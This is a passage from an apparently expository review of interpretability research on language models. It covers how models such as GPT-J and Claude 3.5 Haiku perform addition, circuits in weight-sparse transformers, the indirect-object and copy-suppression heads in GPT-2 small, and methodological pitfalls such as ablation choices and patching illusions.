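| Period of dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
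| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |

As in the small networks, one dial isn't enough in practice, because neighbouring numbers on the last dial are only 3.6 degrees apart. The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195, which share a position on that dial.

This account also fits the model's mistakes. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum, over the four dials, of the cosine of how far its angle is from the correct one. Then the correct answer, 95, scores 4, while 94 and 96 score 1.12. But 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they match 95 on three dials and are close on the fourth. Errors of exactly 10 should therefore be common, and they made up 73.6% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failures to carry a digit caused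 these errors.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not explain how GPT-J combines two helices into one, which is the central step. The paper could not find where the model does the necessary multiplication, and the clock account of modular addition had the same gap.

The fit is also incomplete at the level of neurons. GPT-J can answer 80% of the prompts correctly with only 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%. When the researchers replaced the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves, it performed about 75% as well as with the real inputs. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, which they think probably uses modified or additional methods. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation, so it may miss some of the ways numbers are represented.

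### Two paths to one answer

In 2025 researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They broke its activations into learned features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and mapped which features influenced which others. They found that the model computes the last digit of the answer and estimates its size in parallel.

On the exact path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table. That pair feature then activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to one for "the sum is near 92". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

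The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of particular features. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the exact path but left most of the approximate one intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91, so the simple description doesn't fully predict the effects.

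The table entry for 6 and 9 is a narrow rule, but the model uses it widely. It was also active in a list of academic citations, where the model had to add 36 to 1959 to predict the publication year of a journal's 36th volume. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

No single number measures how much of Claude's addition this account explains. The simplified diagram leaves out necessary but less interesting features, such as those that recognise a maths problem, and the researchers chose not to measure how well such selections of features explain the behaviour. Even their largest set of features for this model had a reconstruction error of about 22%. The method also didn't explain how attention heads choose which tokens to attend to.

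When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This explanation is neat and familiar, but it doesn't match the paths the researchers found.

### Where the accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work on arithmetic into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models use no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models learn a complex mathematical one. But much of their evidence is compatible, because the two teams describe the models at different levels.

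Suppose a neuron's input is cos(36° × (s − 5)), where s is the sum, and the neuron is active when this exceeds 0.9. It is then active only for sums that end in 5. One team would say that it follows the rule "the result ends in 5", and the other that it reads the dial with period 10. Similarly, Claude's exact path corresponds to the period-10 dial, and its approximate path corresponds roughly to the period-100 dial and the straight line. A correct last digit with a poor estimate would also give an answer that is off by 10, so the errors of 10 don't favour the helix over these paths.

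Many different neurons can carry out one algorithm, as in the pizza account of modular addition. But researchers could treat those neurons as a single mechanism only because they had worked out how the neurons' outputs combine. Nobody has done this for the thousands of neurons that language models use to add, so the heuristics may be pieces of one algorithm, or the helix may be only a good summary of many separate rules.

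The accounts do conflict about features that don't repeat at regular intervals. Claude has some for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and a few periodic components can't describe these. The helix may be a good approximation if such features contribute little, but if they contribute a lot, it leaves out a real part of the mechanism.

The size of the numbers is another problem for the claim that models have a general algorithm. GPT-J answered 80.5% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums correctly, but only 23% of those from Nikankin and colleagues, which included numbers up to 300. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions that improved the results. But they also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so its method for adding two-digit numbers may apply only to that range.

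More recent work gives some support to a shared mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B reasons about things that repeat in cycles, such as days of the week. To find the day four days after Friday, the model does ordinary addition in base 10 and then converts the result to the cycle. If Monday is 1, Friday is 5, and adding 4 gives 9, which corresponds to day 2, Tuesday. The most elegant method would have been to turn a dial with seven positions. The model uses the same addition mechanism in several domains, with 28 neurons that write to dials of different periods.

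This is evidence of unification, since we would not expect separate heuristics for days, months and hours to share an addition step. It also shows that a model can use a general method other than the one a researcher would find neatest. The paper does not claim that other models work this way, and the tasks all involve addition. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

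### Making networks simple by training

Researchers can change training to require simple mechanisms. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

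They measured simplicity on 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from the sparse model severely harmed its performance on the task.

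The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records its type. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the type from the second neuron to the end of the string.

Another circuit predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit is right in both cases. But in a text of 20 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.1, so the circuit wrongly predicts one closing bracket.

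Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that the full model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. They could also make it fail by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. A circuit simple enough to draw can therefore still implement a heuristic. Sparse training made the mechanism easier to find, but the model still didn't learn to count brackets properly.

The published circuits are also among the neatest, since the team picked three tasks for close study whose circuits looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. The description of the bracket circuit omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

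For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Wider models improve both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

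A clean circuit in a sparse model is weak evidence about dense models, because the sparse model's training selected for clean circuits. Identical outputs can come from very different mechanisms, as in the two networks that draw the same skull. Gao and colleagues also found larger circuits in the dense model, which suggests that it does not do the tasks in the same compact way.

They offer two kinds of evidence for a connection between the sparse and dense models. First, long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models average over the text too, although another mechanism could fail on the same inputs. Second, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the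 dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The bridge experiments show that the dense model has directions that correspond to parts of the sparse circuit, but it may also compute the answer in other ways, and the experiments cover only two tasks in a four-layer model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained, unlike weights in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. In a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, that would make 99.9% of the weights interpretable before anyone had looked at them, so only the result for nonzero weights helps much in understanding how the model works.

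### How explanations grow with the accuracy demanded

One way to distinguish an algorithm from a collection of heuristics is to measure how much longer the shortest explanation gets as researchers demand more accuracy. Suppose one algorithm takes 3,000 bits to state and predicts 99.9% of a model's behaviour. Suppose also that a rival explanation consists of 40-bit rules and needs ten times as many of them for each tenfold reduction in error.

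| Accuracy demanded | One algorithm | Many rules |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,000 bits | 400 bits |
| 99% | 3,000 bits | 4,000 bits |
| 99.9% | 3,000 bits | 40,000 bits |

At 90%, the rules are the shorter explanation even if the model uses the algorithm. So we can't tell which it uses from a single score, such as the 0.96 for the heuristic circuit or the 75% for the fitted waves. We can tell from the whole curve, which should level off if the model follows one algorithm and keep rising if it uses many heuristics.

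Some researchers have already drawn parts of such curves. Nikankin and colleagues plotted faithfulness against the number of neurons, and Gao and colleagues plotted the size of circuits against the loss they had to reach. Gao and colleagues found that even sparse models need more connections for greater accuracy. But these counts don't measure the length of an explanation, since a single formula may describe thousands of neurons.

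The helix is an elegant account of how the model represents numbers in addition, but describing what the neurons do takes more bits with fitted waves than with rule labels. The waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted have 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, so describing 4,587 neurons at 8 bits per number takes about a million bits. If Nikankin and colleagues had a list of 4,000 possible rules, labelling each of their 3,200 neurons with one rule would take 12 bits per neuron, or about 38,000 bits in total. This comparison favours the labels, however, because a wave predicts how strongly a neuron responds to every sum, while a label only roughly predicts which sums activate it.

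A fair comparison would require both explanations to predict the same things equally well. Researchers should score them on how well they predict the effects of interventions, such as replacing the activation for 36 with the one for 46 or disabling a group of neurons, including the cases where the model then gives a wrong answer. Scoring them only on the model's answers isn't enough, because "it returns a + b" takes a few bits to state and predicts 98% of Llama3.1-8B's answers, but doesn't describe any mechanism.

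They should also vary the range of numbers. Going from two-digit to three-digit numbers gives 100 times as many addition problems. An algorithm based on dials might need only one more dial, with a period of 1,000, while a collection of narrow rules would need many more rules.

In the pizza account, a neuron's frequency and phase determine both what it responds to and which answers it promotes. A similar formula for GPT-J would describe each neuron with one of four periods (2 bits) and a phase (8 bits) instead of 27 separate numbers, shrinking the description from about a million bits to about 46,000. If this shorter description predicted the effects of interventions as well as the separate fits do, the neurons would be parts of one algorithm. If accuracy fell sharply, and researchers could restore it only by describing the neurons one at a time, "many heuristics" would be the better explanation.

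## Do researchers set aside what does not fit?

Critics of neat explanations claim that a preference for them leads researchers to discount the evidence against them. To test this, one could survey researchers about what they left out of their papers, although the answers would depend on memory and candour. Independent readers could also check a random sample of papers and record whether each one states how much it leaves unexplained and how the team chose its examples. Other researchers could test published explanations on new inputs to see whether they fit worse than reported.

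Even then, it would be unclear whether taste was responsible. Testing this would require showing interpretability researchers a neat explanation and a messy one that fit the data equally well, and seeing which they believed. The evidence below is less direct. It comes from experiments on students and other adults, recordings of three scientists at work, and what interpretability teams have disclosed about their own results.

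### How strongly people prefer simple explanations

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) gave university students a puzzle about a sick alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases each cause one of them. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

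Another 144 students learned how many of 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two. If those two occur independently, about 268 × 280 / 750 = 100 aliens have both, so the pair is twice as probable as the single disease. Yet 67% of the students still chose the single disease, and 39% did so even when the pair was ten times as probable. As a group, they behaved as if they used the frequencies correctly but started out thinking the simpler explanation was about four times as probable (95% interval 2.3 to 6), so the frequencies had to favour the pair by about that much before half of them would choose it. This initial preference counts simplicity twice, because multiplying the frequencies already penalises the pair for positing two diseases.

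A further experiment is closer to what critics suspect, because it suggests that a simple explanation can distort people's memory of the data. Instead of reading the numbers, 108 students saw pictures of aliens with and without each disease. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease when the pair was twice as probable as the single disease. In that case, students who chose the single disease later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%.

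The preference was also easy to weaken. When Lombrozo told students how many aliens had both diseases, 17% chose the simpler explanation, compared with 61% of students who had to work the number out. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made much less difference. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they aren't given the relevant probability. This suggests that reporting a number for how much data an explanation of a network leaves unexplained may do more good than warning researchers about bias.

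People don't always prefer the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults, who strongly preferred simplicity when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, as in the alien puzzle. The preference was modest when there was only one effect, and under another causal structure they preferred the complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simpler explanations generally have a higher prior probability, but complex ones often account better for the data. People may also favour explanations that predict no unobserved effects, as in the experiment about the woman who painted her nails in the shower. That tendency would make unifying accounts of networks less appealing, because they make many predictions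 that nobody has checked yet.

### Does this carry over to specialists?

The evidence on specialists is thinner and points the other way. Lombrozo describes a 1994 experiment by David Lagnado in which 20 computer science graduate students answered a similar medical question. None preferred the simpler explanation when it was less probable. But Lagnado told them the probability of having both diseases, and each student saw several versions of the question, which made its purpose fairly obvious. The result could therefore be due to the design as easily as to the students' training. Researchers who study neural networks have similar training, but they aren't told the probabilities of the explanations they compare.

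In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton recorded two astronomers for 53 minutes and a physicist for 15 as they analysed their own data. They counted how often the scientists referred back to a feature while the same image was still on the screen. The astronomers referred back to each unexpected feature 7.4 times on average and to each expected one 1.7 times. For the physicist, the figures were 5.0 and 1.2. The scientists also usually proposed a hypothesis soon after noticing an anomaly, but rarely did so for something they expected.

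These scientists didn't ignore surprising data. But there were only three of them, they knew a camera was recording them, and the study measured what they paid attention to in the office, not what they later published. It also couldn't count anomalies the scientists didn't notice.

### Seven responses to an anomaly

"Setting aside" data can mean several things. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) draws on the history of science and studies of students to distinguish seven responses to data that contradict a theory. The responses differ in whether the person accepts the data, explains them, and changes the theory.

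| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No |
| Reject | No | Yes, as error, chance or fraud | No |
| Exclude as outside the theory's subject | Need not decide | No | No |
| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make a peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Only in minor parts |
| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | In its core |

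Chinn and Brewer argued in 1993 that scientists respond to anomalous data in the same basic ways as students and other adults. The historical examples show that scientists use each response on the list, but not how often. *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) tested the list and generally supported it, but added an eighth response.

Sharkey and colleagues say that when a test contradicts interpretability researchers' account of a network, the researchers should either break the network into better parts or improve their hypotheses about what the parts do. Either would change the account, whereas five of the seven responses leave it unchanged.

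Keeping a theory unchanged when a result contradicts it is often sensible. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that scientists who dismiss every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time. But a general reason for doubt can be used to dismiss any particular result. In one experiment Chinn and Brewer review, people trying to discover a rule were told that data contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often assumed that any data contradicting their hypothesis were wrong. Researchers who know that some of a sparse autoencoder's error may be noise could likewise dismiss the part that isn't.

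Published papers are a poor place to look for anomalies that researchers ignored, because researchers don't mention the anomalies they ignore. Papers can show the other responses to anomalies, and research on one well-known circuit includes several of them.

### Heads that lower the right answer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

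They chose the task partly because a short algorithm can solve it: find the names, remove any that appear twice, and output the one left. The circuit they found has a group of heads for each step. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

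Two heads did not fit this account. Heads 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 also attend to the right name, but then lower its score. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers, and speculated that they help the model "hedge" against heavily penalized mistakes. Surprisingly, the score difference fell by only 5% when the researchers disabled all three name movers. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers selected the eight most influential as "backup name movers".

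Chinn and Brewer would call this response subtyping, a kind of peripheral change. Someone who sees a zebra without stripes can keep most of a theory of zebras by dividing zebras into striped and unstriped kinds. Similarly, Wang and colleagues kept the three-step algorithm and added new kinds of name mover, for a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

The additions made the explanation longer without improving its main score. With everything outside the 26-head circuit fixed at its average activation, the score difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, or 87% of the model's performance. A circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, or about 3%. A team that cared only about simplicity and a high score would have published the smaller circuit.

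Wang and colleagues used a completeness test to show what was wrong with the smaller circuit. They removed the same heads from a circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. If a model has two separate mechanisms that can each do a task, a circuit with only one of them will match the model perfectly until someone disables that mechanism. The model will then still work, but the circuit won't. Removing random sets of heads revealed this kind of failure in the smaller circuit but not in the larger one.

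The larger circuit failed a harder version of the test. Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads on which it would do worst, and found some where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original score difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation, so the researchers left them for future work, which is an example of abeyance. They reported the size of the failure and mentioned in the abstract that gaps remain in their understanding.

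They mostly left the multilayer perceptrons out of the study. In the main experiments, they intervened only on attention heads. Disabling one perceptron at a time usually did little harm, but the model could no longer do the task when every perceptron after the first layer was disabled. They list the perceptrons among the components they don't understand.

The choice of score can also hide misfit from researchers. Comparing only two names counts a prompt as a success even if the model assigns a higher probability to some other word, and the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the task. Part of the gap between that figure and 99.3% may come from a stricter definition of success. A perfect explanation of how the model chooses between the two names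 could still leave many of these failures unexplained.

### What the negative heads were doing

About a year later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained head 10.7 by studying it on ordinary text. They found that it mostly does one thing, in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict that a word from the text will appear again. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
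2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Likewise, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers are copying it with high confidence. In this task the copied word is correct, so suppressing it makes the prediction worse. Across ordinary text, suppressing copies improves the model's predictions on average. The head looked like an anomaly because the researchers first found it in a task where its usual behaviour does harm.

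The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7%, when the model predicts the token, this makes the head attend to it more than to any other.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered each token's own score. On average, this changed the model's predictions about 23% as much as removing the head's whole direct effect did, so copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

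They had also looked at individual examples, sampled from the 5% of cases where the head helped most, and 80% of those were copy suppression. By itself, the 80% might reflect how they chose the cases. The 76.9% avoids this problem because it is an average over ordinary text, including the many places where the head does little.

Nearly a quarter of the head's effect comes from something other than copy suppression, and McDougall and colleagues can't predict exactly when the head will suppress a copy or how strongly. They also don't know why models learn such heads.

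Their account also partly explains the second surprise, that the model keeps working without its name movers. When nothing copies "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so they stop lowering the right answer's score. This accounts for 39% of the recovery in later heads. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which work differently.

The case supports the critics' view that a finding that doesn't fit an explanation can be a sign of a different mechanism, but not their suspicion that researchers would discard it. Wang and colleagues identified the two heads by number and measured their effect, which made it easy for another team to study them.

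Tools could discard such evidence without anyone choosing to. McDougall and colleagues warn that some automated methods look only for parts that help with a task, so they would miss the negative heads. Evidence can also be lost when an explanation is retold. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of this circuit, which identifies head 10.7 by number but calls it a "subject suppressor" that lowers the score of the wrong name. That would make the head helpful, and the circuit tidier than the one Wang and colleagues found. One answer from a language model is not evidence about researchers, but it does show that an AI agent that "rediscovers" this circuit may only be remembering it, so its success would not count as an independent replication.

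### Putting the residual in the diagram

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) include what their method leaves unexplained in their diagrams. They replace a model's multilayer perceptrons with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the perceptrons' outputs at that layer and later ones. For an 18-layer test model, their largest transcoder led to the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

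Because the substitute disagrees with the original model half the time, it is unreliable on any particular prompt. The researchers therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt they study, adding back whatever the reconstructions missed. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation (a rescaling of activations) at their values in the original model. The copy's output on that prompt then matches the original's exactly.

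They draw an attribution graph from this copy. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the errors. An arrow shows how much one node contributes to another, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature receives 2 from an earlier feature, 1 from an input token and 3 from an error node. Half of its input then comes from something the graph doesn't explain. No arrows lead into an error node, so a reader can see what the unexplained part affects but not what produced it.

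The full graphs are too large to read, with up to millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune them by keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. The rule should keep an error node that matters a lot, but it could remove many weak contributions even if they matter together. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group similar features and draw a simpler diagram, and what it shows depends on their judgement.

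The method also leaves out things that error nodes don't cover. In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that "National" mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. This is plausible, but the graph can't confirm it because the method takes the attention patterns as given. In the taxonomy's terms, the anomaly is excluded, meaning that it falls in an area the method was not designed to explain.

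Researchers at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that this share was hard to quantify and that the examples they published were successes.

### Hand-picked examples

Critics including Tilman Räuker and Stephen Casper have complained that interpretability research relies too much on hand-picked examples. A successful example shows that a method can work, but readers also need to know how many attempts failed. Ten clear circuits out of ten attempts would suggest that most of a model's behaviour is easy to explain, while ten out of 40 would suggest that most of it is hard to explain. The estimated success rate of a quarter for Claude 3.5 Haiku gives readers a rough idea of how often attempts fail, but the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which results were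 satisfying.

Selection can also happen before anyone collects data. Wang and colleagues say they picked a task with an understandable algorithm, and for close study Gao and colleagues picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple. These choices don't make the resulting explanations false, but we can learn little from them about tasks that researchers passed over because they looked messy. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour.

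Researchers may choose a task because much is already known about it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives the existing research on the circuit as one reason for using indirect object identification, and easily scored answers as another. Reusing a task makes results easier to compare, but it also means that several papers on one circuit are not independent evidence that circuits are common.

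The critics are therefore right that published examples are unrepresentative, and some of the researchers they criticise say so themselves. But choosing clean cases is different from discounting what doesn't fit within a case. Wang and colleagues chose a clean case but did not discount what their explanation failed to fit. An audit would have to record the two practices separately, because choosing tasks at random would help with the first and reporting what each explanation leaves unexplained would help with the second.

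### Postponing a residual

A researcher who discounts a residual treats it as irrelevant to the explanation, while one who postpones it accepts that it counts against the explanation but works on something else for now. The two can look alike at first. Trickett and colleagues recorded astronomers who found a region of a galaxy with plenty of gas but no sign of new stars. After several hypotheses failed, one astronomer said, "Gloss over it", and they moved on. But they kept coming back to the region, proposed four more hypotheses, and were still discussing it about 20 minutes after first noticing it, including whether to collect more data.

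An observer who had left after "Gloss over it" would have recorded the wrong response, and someone who reads only one paper can make the same mistake. Chughtai and colleagues could not explain how their networks multiplied matrices with a ReLU, and only later teams' work showed how much that gap mattered. Postponing is easier to recognise when researchers report the size of the misfit, identify the parts of the network involved, and lower their claims accordingly. The treatment of the negative heads meets this standard. The treatment of the sets of heads that broke the larger circuit mostly does too, although Wang and colleagues could say little about why those sets had that effect.

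People who postpone a problem often expect to solve it without giving up their theory, and they can be wrong. Chinn and Brewer give the example of Mercury's orbit, which did not quite fit Newton's laws. In the late 1800s physicists assumed that someone would eventually find a Newtonian explanation, but the solution was Einstein's general relativity. Because physicists had kept the discrepancy on record, it could later serve as evidence for the new theory.

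Postponing does more harm if people use the explanation in the meantime as though it were complete. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design sentences that might lead GPT-2 small to the wrong answer. After introducing John and Mary, they repeated the right name in an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. Both names then appear twice, so removing duplicates no longer identifies the answer. As the explanation had led them to expect, the model made more errors, giving the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. But "remove duplicated names" doesn't explain how the model still got most of these sentences right. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover. Researchers studying the circuit could leave the question of how the model handles such sentences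 for later, unless someone was relying on it to do so.

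## Which tests can overturn an attractive explanation?

Wang and colleagues found the gaps in their circuit by running tests that it could fail. Such tests limit the influence of a preference for neat explanations, because a wrong prediction counts against an explanation however attractive it is. But each test detects only some kinds of error. For instance, the interventions on networks that combine shuffles couldn't show whether those networks track cosets, because networks without useful cosets responded in the same way.

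### New inputs

Researchers often explain a simplified version of a network instead of the network itself. They may keep only the few directions along which its activations vary most, or sort the activations into clusters and treat each cluster as one state. If the simplified version gives the same outputs, they assume that an explanation of it also holds for the original.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions of a network still match the original on data unlike the training data. They trained transformers on controlled datasets, including a code completion task and the Dyck languages, which consist of correctly balanced brackets such as ( [ ] ). They then compared each network with its simplified version. The match was consistently closer on familiar data than on data that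 differed from it systematically. The simplified version sometimes failed on new data that the original handled correctly, and sometimes did better than the original.

The first kind of failure can arise when a direction matters only for rare inputs. Suppose a network records bracket depths of 1 to 3 along one direction and greater depths along another. If only one training token in 1,000 is deeply nested, the second direction accounts for a tiny share of the variance, so a researcher who keeps 99% of the variance will probably drop it. The simplified version will agree with the network on nearly every training token but fail on deep brackets that the network gets right.

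A simplified version of a network can fail to describe the network because it gives better answers. This failure is easier to mistake for success than one where the answers get worse. It can happen when the network has learned a flawed rule that affects only unusual inputs, and simplifying the network removes the rule.

Testing an explanation on new inputs can refute a claim about its scope, but only for the kinds of input that researchers think to try. It also can't distinguish between mechanisms that give the same outputs, such as those of the two networks that draw the same skull. These tests are most useful when an explanation predicts something unexpected. For example, researchers used the bracket circuit in a sparse model to predict that the model would make errors on long lists.

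### Interventions that create the effect they measure

Researchers often patch a network's activations to learn which mechanism it uses, replacing part of an activation with the value it has on another input. A corresponding change in the output is evidence that the patched part is responsible, but patching a single direction can produce such a change even when the network never uses that direction.

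Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (u, v). The first is 1 for French prompts and −1 for English ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but if it is positive, a later layer makes French words more likely. Another part of the network determines the language of the reply. A researcher looking for a direction that controls the language tries the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). An English activation, (−1, 0), lies at −0.71 along the diagonal, and a French one, (1, 0), lies at 0.71. Patching adds the difference, 1.41 times the diagonal or (1, 1), to the English activation.

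| Patched from French into English | Activation afterwards | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| u only | (1, 0) | None |
| v only | (−1, 0) | None |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal only | (0, 1) | More French |

The diagonal combines u, which tracks the language of the prompt, with v, which can change the language of the output, so it can look like the network's language switch even though neither component does both. Patching the diagonal changes the output's language by pushing v to a value it never has on ordinary text, which opens a dormant pathway. A researcher can detect this by patching u and v separately, patching the whole activation, or checking whether the patched values fall within their usual range.

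Makelov and colleagues warned of this illusion in 2023. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in defence of their own method, which uses gradient descent to search for such directions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, summarise one of Wu and colleagues' arguments: an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute ends once each side says what the explanation is for.

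The example supports the reply only in part, because success with one kind of manipulation doesn't guarantee success with another. Reading the diagonal reveals the language of the prompt, and patching it changes the output. But if someone deleted the weights that read v to stop the model from replying in French, its output on ordinary text wouldn't change.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

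A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what researchers substitute for the parts they ablate. Suppose a model scores the right answer 4 points above the wrong one. A proposed circuit supplies 3 of those points. A part outside the circuit supplies the other point on every task prompt, but averages −1 on ordinary text.

| Value given to the outside part | Remaining difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
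| Its average on the task's prompts | 4 | 100% |
| Zero | 3 | 75% |
| Its average on ordinary text | 2 | 50% |

The circuit is the same in every row. It scores 100% when we test whether the part outside the circuit helps to tell one prompt of the task from another, and less when we test whether that part contributes at all. A researcher who chose the method after seeing the scores could report any of the three. Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that the scores of circuits in transformers change with the ablation method, so the 87% for the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small applies only to the kind of ablation that produced it.

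Bushnaq and colleagues measured a larger effect of this kind with transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a model's multilayer perceptrons. A transcoder can receive either clean inputs, which are those the original model would have produced, or inputs that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. Some transcoders trained on clean inputs to preserve the model's output raised its loss by only 0.18 when tested on clean inputs. Transcoders trained this way raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when errors accumulated, more than doubling the original 2.71. Those trained with accumulated errors also did badly on clean inputs, because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the perceptrons. A high score on only one of these tests can therefore overstate how well the transcoders copy the model.

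### Networks with random weights

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many places that some matched by chance.

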